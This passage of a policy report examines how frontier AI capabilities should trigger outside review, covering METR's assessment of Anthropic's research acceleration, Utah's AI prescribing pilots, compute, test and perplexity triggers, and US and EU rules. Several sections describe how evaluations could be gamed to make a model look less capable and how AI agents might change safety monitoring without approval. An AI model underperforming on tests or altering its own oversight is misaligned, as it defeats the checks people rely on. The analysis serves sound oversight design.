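Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. By its own account, the company spent much of 2026 just below it. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In a private version, it wrote that the pace had plausibly more than doubled, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

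METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, had read both versions. It had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including data on benchmarks and computing power. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

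METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, from an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than they do.

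METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the overall rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI's share alone would raise it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below 2. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4. An assessor could therefore place Anthropic above or below a factor of 2 without misreading the data.

Readers can't settle the question by checking METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. But because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's reading of documents that METR found ambiguous.

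In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

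On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A threshold based on expected progress allows review to begin before the dangerous capability exists. But outsiders can check a measurement much more easily than a forecast, and a developer could avoid review by predicting slower progress. Anthropic also left open whether its current models had already met the threshold.

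| Criterion | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and irreversibility | Nobody knows. Faster research hurts no one directly, but could produce dangerous models before anyone is ready for them | 3 by default |
| Harm to people who never chose the product | Also unknown, but any catastrophe would mostly affect outsiders | 3 by default |
| Novelty | No earlier model is known to have accelerated AI research this much | 3 |
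| Poorly understood failure | Researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret the evidence | 3 |
| Slow or hidden detection | The speed-up shows most clearly in unreleased models, which outsiders do not see | 3 |
| Autonomy | AI does a growing part of the work, but people still direct it | 2 |
| The developer's interest | Anthropic holds the data, makes the forecast and decides what the public can read | 3 |

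This capability needs full outside review, mainly because unknown severity counts as severe until an outsider decides otherwise. METR's view of the July models could count as such a decision for those models, though it would count for more if a regulator had chosen METR and Anthropic had not controlled what METR could publish. As with the Medicare breach, a review at release would come too late, because a developer can use a model for research for months before selling it.

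Assessors disagree widely about severity here. Mowshowitz expects that if AI takes over AI research as quickly as current trends suggest, the result will probably kill everyone. Someone else might see a software company whose engineers have better tools, score severity as 1 and leave the matter to Anthropic. Evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power that stops AI from speeding up research much further, would support the lower score. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. An assessor who wanted to lower the severity score would need to see that analysis.

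### Prescribing acne treatments

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. It can choose only from a short list of topical products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, each looser than the last. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

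Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state division that licenses professionals signed the contract with Nolla. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm and from suggesting that the state endorses its product. It also provides for outside auditors, whom the AI policy office vets.

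| Criterion | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and irreversibility | Mostly irritated skin, or a delay in diagnosing something else | 1 |
| Harm to people who never chose the product | Only the patient uses the treatment | 0 |
| Novelty | An AI had not done this in the US before, but doctors know the drugs well | 2 |
| Poorly understood failure | A physician can compare each decision with ordinary practice | 1 |
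| Slow or hidden detection | Patients can see their own skin and complain | 1 |
| Autonomy | None for the first 100 patients, but considerable after 500 | 0, later 2 |
| The developer's interest | Nolla sells subscriptions, so turning patients away may cost it money | 2 |

An AI regulator could leave this capability to Nolla's own testing, because Utah's licensing authorities already oversee it and a second review would mostly repeat their work. The mildest of the four capabilities is therefore under the strictest outside control. Nolla had to get the state's permission before it started because prescribing already required a licence, while OpenAI needed no one's permission to give a research agent access to the internet.

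A dispute over an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, shows how assessors can disagree about autonomy. Here too, physician review loosens in stages. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension because they feared that the AI would authorise refills without proper oversight. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was still approving every renewal. The board was worried about the later stages, while the state was defending the first. Some drugs for chronic conditions can do serious harm if taken wrongly, so severity might well score 2, and the autonomy score would then determine the route. An assessor should score the least supervised stage that the agreement allows, since the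 company will reach it without a new application if all goes well.

The officials also listed as a safeguard that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. Six months later Utah allowed Nolla's AI to start them, though for milder drugs. Each step is defensible, but the record with medical devices is a reason to compare a new pilot with ordinary medical practice as well as with the last pilot.

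Nolla's review route depends most on which drugs its AI can prescribe. Isotretinoin, an oral acne drug, can cause severe birth defects. If the AI could prescribe it, severity would rise to 3 and an outside reviewer would have to examine the AI first, even if the company still described the product as "acne treatment". The staged review would not be enough to make that safe, because it could miss rates of harm that are tolerable for irritated skin but not for birth defects. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one it could still be as high as 0.6%.

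### The four routes compared

Assessors disagree mainly about severity for the first three capabilities and about autonomy for prescribing. The last row shows the route for each capability if the opposing assessor is right. The route shown for prescribing also requires that assessor to raise severity to 2, because autonomy only decides close cases.

| | Weapons help | Action on networks | AI research | Acne prescribing |
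|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 3 | 3 | 3 by default | 1 |
| Route | Full outside review | Full outside review | Full outside review | Developer's own testing, under existing medical oversight |
| Latest time for the review | Before release | Before the model gets open internet access | Before heavy use inside the company | No separate AI review |
| Criterion in dispute | Severity: is there a plausible route to a weapon? | Severity: actual or possible harm? | Severity: better tools or a path to catastrophe? | Autonomy: first stage or last? |
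| What would change the route | A large trial that finds no help from current models | Tested limits on what the agent can reach | Evidence of a bottleneck, open to an outside reviewer | A more dangerous drug on the list |
| Route if the other assessor is right | Still full outside review | Developer's own testing | Developer's own testing | Light outside review |

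## Turning criteria into legal triggers

Two assessors can disagree about whether a capability's severity is a 1 or a 3, so a legal requirement needs a firmer basis than a severity score. If a statute required developers to get outside review for "severe" capabilities, each developer would decide for itself whether its model qualified, and a court might disagree only after the release. Lawmakers therefore need a trigger, a fact that a company can check in advance and a regulator can confirm later. Device makers mostly have one, because they can look up their product in the FDA's list of device types. Nobody has written such a list for AI capabilities, so lawmakers have to use a measurable proxy that tends to rise with the danger.

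The main candidates for a legal trigger are the amount of computing used in training, the developer's revenue, the model's results on capability tests, and general measures of ability such as perplexity.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

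A developer can estimate the amount of computation used in training before it starts, since it has to reserve the chips, and a regulator can check the figure against bills for computing and electricity. No test results are available that early. But the figure doesn't show what the model learned, whether virology or poetry. It also doesn't account for abilities that a model gains after training, for example when its developer gives it new tools or more time to work on each problem.

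A developer could try to stay under the threshold by training a model in stages and calling each stage a new model. The July text of a bill in Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would prevent this by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to address. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations, so it could stay under the threshold unless the law also counts the large model's training.

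Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, 18 months after lawmakers set a threshold, a developer could match the performance of a model at the threshold with about a fifth of the compute (0.5^(18/8) ≈ 0.21). Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold. An old threshold can therefore both exclude dangerous models and include harmless ones.

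### Company revenue

A company's revenue can't show which of its models is dangerous. Lawmakers use it mainly to spare small firms. In Illinois, for example, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Cooley. Revenue is still somewhat related to risk, because a company with high sales usually has many users, so a fault in its model will reach more people.

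A revenue test misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act adds a spending test but still misses it. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a developer counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must pass both tests, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would fall into neither category. Requiring either test instead of both would cover that laboratory, and would add few other companies if the rule still applied only to those that had trained a frontier model.

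A revenue threshold is hard to evade at low cost. A parent company could move its AI laboratory into a separate firm with low sales, but a law can count affiliates' revenue together, as the FRONTIER Act does. Delaying sales to stay below the threshold would cost the company more than most reviews would.

A revenue threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, although a growing industry will push more companies over it. According to PolicyRisk, an official could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by rule, with a review at least every two years and 180 days' notice. Raising them would help smaller companies as the industry grows, but a regulator who discovered that a small company had a dangerous model would need a lower threshold.

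### Results on capability tests

A capability test comes closest to the criteria for outside review because it measures what the model can do. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons work this way, and several laws now require large developers to have thresholds too. The laws generally let the company decide where the thresholds lie, so a developer could set its threshold high enough never to cross it. For instance, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* requires a developer's safety framework to cover "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk.

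Tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and often measure the others badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It is also easy to make a model look less capable than it is. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will most likely see a failure, while one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). A developer that wants to avoid review could run few attempts, withhold useful tools, or test a version trained to refuse. A legal trigger would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, and the model version, as well as the pass mark.

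Triggers based on test results also become outdated faster than the others. In testimony on AI bills in Massachusetts, the Cato Institute argued that changes in the technology make evaluation criteria irrelevant almost as soon as they are introduced. This is a better reason to keep particular tests out of statutes and let an agency replace them as needed than it is for states not to regulate. Cato argued against state regulation because it expected states to end up with inconsistent measurements.

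If the developer runs the test that triggers an outside review, it has a great deal of power over whether its own model gets one. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by combining two triggers. Training compute would determine which models have to take a test chosen by the regulator, and the results would determine which of those go to a reviewer.

### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

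At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p1 to pN, then

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a model would reach the limit when its perplexity fell far enough.

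If perplexity were the legal trigger, a regulator would not have to guess in advance which capability will be dangerous, because predicting text well requires many kinds of knowledge. Developers can also track perplexity throughout training. But that breadth makes perplexity a poor way to choose a reviewer, because a drop doesn't reveal whether the model has become better at biology or at tax law.

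Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its text prediction. A company near the limit could therefore switch its chips to reinforcement learning, and its model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

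A developer could also raise the perplexity on purpose. If a model gives the right word a probability of 90% and one alternative 10%, its perplexity on that word is 1.11 (1/0.9). An adjustment that makes every prediction less confident might change the probabilities to 75% and 25%, which would raise the perplexity to 1.33, but the model would still choose the same word. A regulator with access to the full probabilities could undo this adjustment, but it would have to run the model itself instead of accepting the company's figure.

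Choosing the test text is also difficult. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own private code, so the models were less likely to have been trained on it, but other companies can't repeat the measurement. A shared limit would need a text that every model could be tested on and none had been trained on.

Perplexity limits may also become outdated quickly. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Models that seemed years from reaching a limit on the old trend could reach it within months on the new one. This faster fall makes perplexity useful as a general warning, but a regulator would still need capability tests to decide what to review.

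### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, for example because it has many users. The arrangement resembles the De Novo route for medical devices, which also sets a strict default that a developer can escape by supplying evidence.

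Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to use an outside tester. A voluntary Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. The Act's duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

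The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and marking exams. For most of these uses, the maker checks its own system against the requirements and signs a declaration, with no outside review. Some biometric systems need review by a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved and that the maker chooses and pays. The maker can avoid this review by fully applying the official technical standards, where they exist. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body.

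These rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Vietnam's AI law is stricter as written. According to Cooley, it requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

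### State laws that rely on the company's own commitments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose whether outsiders took part, though they do not have to involve any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that regulating early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that later laws can use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

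New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* reports that the legislature first passed a version that required audits, but dropped the requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Starting in January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley writes that the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own published framework. This is an audit in the strict sense and does not evaluate the developer's models. The developer then publishes a redacted report.

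The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, may produce something similar without a law. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December. Reuters (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

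### The objection that no audit standards exist

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, all technology trade groups, opposed the Illinois bill partly for this reason. They called its audits premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. The law's wording partly supports their objection. Cooley says that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few standards or practices for AI safety are generally accepted. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still finding out what evaluators do.

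NYU Stern calls the objection weak, first because the audits begin about 17 months after the governor signed the law, which gives auditors time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to undergo the audits, endorsed the bill. People also have little reason to train as AI auditors or write standards until a law creates demand for the work.

The trade groups' objection is weaker against Illinois's law than against laws that require more, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its written promises without an agreed definition of a safe model. CDT's warning about evaluations applies in full when an evaluator has to judge whether the model itself is dangerous, because that judgment depends on tests that work.

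Even there, the lack of standards is not clearly a reason to wait. The FDA's advisers treated the unvalidated wear tests for metal-on-metal hips as a reason to keep the hips in the strictest class. A lawmaker who expects standards to take time can give the first audits less weight, or set a deadline for the regulator to write its own standards.

### Outside judgement on a schedule

The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that goes further than the three state laws. It would require leading developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, explains that evaluators would judge the danger without relying on the developer's guidelines. They would look for events that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property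 damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

The trigger here is largely the calendar. If a company released a model at a random point between two reviews 120 days apart, the public would have it for an average of 60 days before the next review. Careful companies might arrange a review of each model just before its release, but a company that wanted to avoid awkward findings at launch could release a model just after a review that didn't cover it.

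OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI warns that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. The state itself could not delay a release, but the evaluations could if they took up the time of the company's safety staff. Fowler also complains that different state rules cause confusion. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a company can at least tell easily whether those laws apply to it.

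Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that this put it at odds with other large technology companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the strictest failed.

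The Massachusetts provision may fail too. The Senate added it to an economic development bill that the House had passed without rules on frontier AI, and the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July. The talks were still stuck on 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The bill will fail if the chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

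### The federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, also relied on a schedule. The federal testing institute, which the draft calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license independent verification organizations, and large developers would have to hire one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says these organizations would report twice a year and whenever the institute's director asked. They would check compliance with the law and judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. In return for the federal system, the draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

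The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft in July. It separates audits from assessments more clearly than most proposals do. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. Very large developers also need continuing assessment by a licensed organization, which judges whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment. Its support is consistent with its opposition to the Massachusetts plan, since a single federal rule would address its complaint about confusion.

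Trahan revised the bill in November, and two stronger proposals have joined it. Hashim and colleagues compare all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in when an outsider has to act:

- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations.
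- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses these organizations, but a developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before either internal or public deployment, against standards set by the government.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to premarket approval for medical devices, because a company could not treat the regulator's silence as permission to release a model. The SAFE AI Act would involve the reviewer earlier. It would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", so a company could trigger intervention by improving its models too fast, even if no single model had crossed a threshold. The regulator would need a reliable measure of improvement, which the dispute over perplexity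 shows is hard to find.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. On the trend Ho and colleagues measured, a compute threshold written into the act when it passed could be almost five times too high by the time it applied. The Commerce Secretary, however, would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes these powers in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger. Until the rest of the act took effect, the government would have no regular way to identify which models to halt.

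The table lists the rules as they stood in early December 2026. Where a developer hires the reviewer, it also pays.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Outside reviewer | Timing | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None required, but the Commission can appoint experts | Commission can test after release | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
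| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | A listed use, or a regulated product | Usually none; a notified body for some systems | Before sale | A notified body can refuse a certificate |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | None | Company publishes its own report before release | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | None | Same as California | None |
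| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Same as California | Auditor that the developer hires | Yearly | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A company's agreement to take part | Auditors that the companies hire | Companies hire them by 31 December 2026 | None |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (in conference) | Frontier models from leading developers | Evaluators that the developer hires | At least every 120 days | None |
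| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Large frontier developers | Licensed organization that the developer hires | Twice a year, and on request | Reviewer reports to the regulator |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, revised in November) | July text: 10^26 operations, plus revenue and AI spending | Licensed organization for the largest developers | Continuing | Government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Independent verification organizations | Before release | Developer needs approval |
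| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models | Government evaluators | Before internal or public deployment | Commerce Secretary could block a model |

No US law in force requires an outsider to test a frontier model before release. Illinois has the strictest rule, but its auditors will check commitments only once a year. Among the American proposals, only MONITOR and SAFE AI clearly require an outside decision when a company wants to deploy a model.

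### Review before release or before internal use

A rule tied to public release would not cover the Medicare breach or the use of AI for research inside a company. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

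Some state rules already cover internal use, but they rely on the company's own reports. According to Cooley, Illinois requires a large developer's framework to provide for a review of its risk assessments before "significant internal use", and the developer must send the state regular summaries of the risks. The Massachusetts House amendment would have applied when a company decided to use a model "extensively internally". Neither term is a measurable trigger. A company where twenty engineers run thousands of agents could say in good faith that its use is not yet extensive.

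There are reasonable arguments for waiting until release. A model changes constantly during training, so an early reviewer might examine a version that nobody will ever use. Developers also have to run a model to find out what it can do, so a complete ban on internal use before review would prevent the tests that the reviewer needs. It would also make safety researchers wait for permission to use the model. Fewer people can misuse an internal model, and the company can shut it down quickly if it notices a problem.

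These arguments are strongest for dangers that require a malicious customer, such as help with weapons. For those, review before public release is usually early enough, as long as nobody steals the model first. The arguments are much weaker for an agent that can act on outside networks, because it can harm strangers during an ordinary research task. They also don't help with AI research, where the concern is internal use.

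A law could define its triggers as events that a company can record, rather than use words like "significant". For network attacks, the trigger could be the first time a model gets open access to the internet. For AI research, it could be the first time the model's agents are allowed to change training code or safety monitoring without a person's approval. Alternatively, it could be the point at which they direct a set share of the company's experimental computing, say 10%. The share would be arbitrary, but a regulator could check it in the company's logs. Staff could still test the model in a closed environment before any of these events.

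Developers could game these triggers too, for example by having an employee approve hundreds of changes at once without reading them. This would be harder to detect than an unreviewed public release, which anyone can see. A regulator would need access to the logs, and probably tips from staff, so the whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws would matter more under a rule about internal use than they do now. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also have an advantage, since they would already be inside the company when it made the decision.

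## Exempting updates and similar models

After outsiders have reviewed a model, its developer keeps fixing faults, connecting it to new tools and selling smaller, cheaper versions. If every change needed a full review, reviewers could not keep up. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a developer that updated its model every month would almost always be waiting for an evaluation to finish, and would have a reason to delay safety fixes. Any review system therefore needs a simpler process for small changes.

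Nearly all products can end up taking that path, because a company can present most new products as small changes to old ones. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) reports that from 1979 to 2012 the FDA approved 77 original PMA applications for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which required full review, and 5,829 supplements, which covered changes to approved devices. That is about 76 supplements for each full review. Only 37% of the supplements changed a device's design, but that is still about 28 design changes for each full review.

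### The exemption in the EU Code

The EU's Code contains a lighter path of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Under Appendix 3.5, a developer must bring in qualified outside evaluators for each systemic risk, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, in addition to testing the model itself. The developer chooses the evaluators. They must not depend on it financially, though the Code doesn't say whether an ordinary fee counts as dependence. The developer can do without them in two cases:

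- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.
- The developer has failed to appoint qualified evaluators, despite searching early (for example, with a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notifying any it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these models, must also have received the developer's report.
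- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
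- There are no known differences in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is materially higher.

These conditions resemble the test for substantial equivalence in a 510(k) submission:

| | Substantial equivalence | "Similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Same intended use as the predicate | No materially different route to the harm that the developer can foresee |
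| Technology | Same characteristics, or data showing that the device is as safe and effective | Benchmark scores no higher than the reference's, apart from minor increases |
| Other differences | Must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness | No known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially |
| Old products | A device on sale before May 1976 can be a predicate | A model on sale before July 2025 can be a reference |
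| Knowledge of the old product | The maker can use a competitor's device | The developer needs detailed knowledge, so it will usually use its own model |
| Who decides | FDA staff, before sale | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |
| If the old product proves unsafe | The new device normally keeps its clearance | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the full process |

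The Code is stricter about ability. A model that is clearly more capable than its reference fails the benchmark condition, so a model from before July 2025 can support only new models of about the same ability. The three discontinued hip implants, by contrast, could support new implants decades later. Still, a model that old may not have met the AI Act's requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

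The exemption also applies to one risk at a time, so a developer could use a different reference for each risk, much as DePuy split its predicates. The benchmark condition limits this too, because the new model's general ability can't be much higher than any reference's.

The Code is much weaker on who decides whether a model qualifies for the exemption. The developer picks the benchmarks, runs them and judges whether an increase is minor, and the AI Office doesn't have to agree before release. In practice, this is closer to internal evaluation than to 510(k) clearance. A developer that claims the exemption also no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report, so the outsiders who might notice a mistaken comparison get the least information about it.

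### Large and small versions of one model

The exemption makes most sense when a developer releases a large model and a small version of it together. Suppose outside evaluators have spent a month testing the large model's knowledge of virology. If the small version has the same filters and scores lower on every test, including biology, it is unlikely to pose a danger that the large one did not. Testing it for another month would occupy evaluators who could be examining something new.

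But a small model may be easier to trick into answering a dangerous question, and a benchmark of its knowledge won't measure that. The Code's condition about safeguards helps only if the developer already knows that the small model is easier to trick.

Soder and Oueslati (2025) called for outside assessment by default in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for the think tank interface while the Code was still a draft. They would have exempted a developer only if it could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. They argued that testers have so much discretion over their methods that a developer should not grade its own model. EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. A firm requirement would also give new evaluation organisations the confidence to enter the market, and would cost little compared with the millions or billions that large developers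 spend on training.

The final Code has a similar exemption for failed searches, set at 20 business days (four weeks), but it also exempts similar models. Soder and Oueslati's point about discretion applies to judging whether models are similar, so an outsider should at least check that judgement. The evaluators who examined the large model could do this by rerunning only the light benchmarks on the small one and trying to break its safeguards, probably in days rather than weeks. If the regulator chose and paid them, this would be a light outside review much like 510(k).

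The search exemption has a loophole of its own. A developer could offer so little time or access that no qualified evaluator accepts.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a rule lets each version of a model score up to 3% worse than the last one on a safety measure. After ten updates, the score could fall to 74% of the original (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74). If the original model refused 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests, the tenth update might refuse only about 700 and answer about 300, six times as many as the original's 50.

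If the rule instead compares every version with the original, each one has to refuse at least 922 requests. The first update could just pass, but a second 3% loss would lower the number to 894, and that version would fail.

Dangerous abilities can drift upwards in the same way. If a developer could disregard a 3% increase each time, the tenth update would score 34% higher than the original. The Code allows this only if an exempted model can become the next reference. A reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes exempted models as having skipped parts of it, which suggests that they don't qualify. But the conditions don't clearly rule them out.

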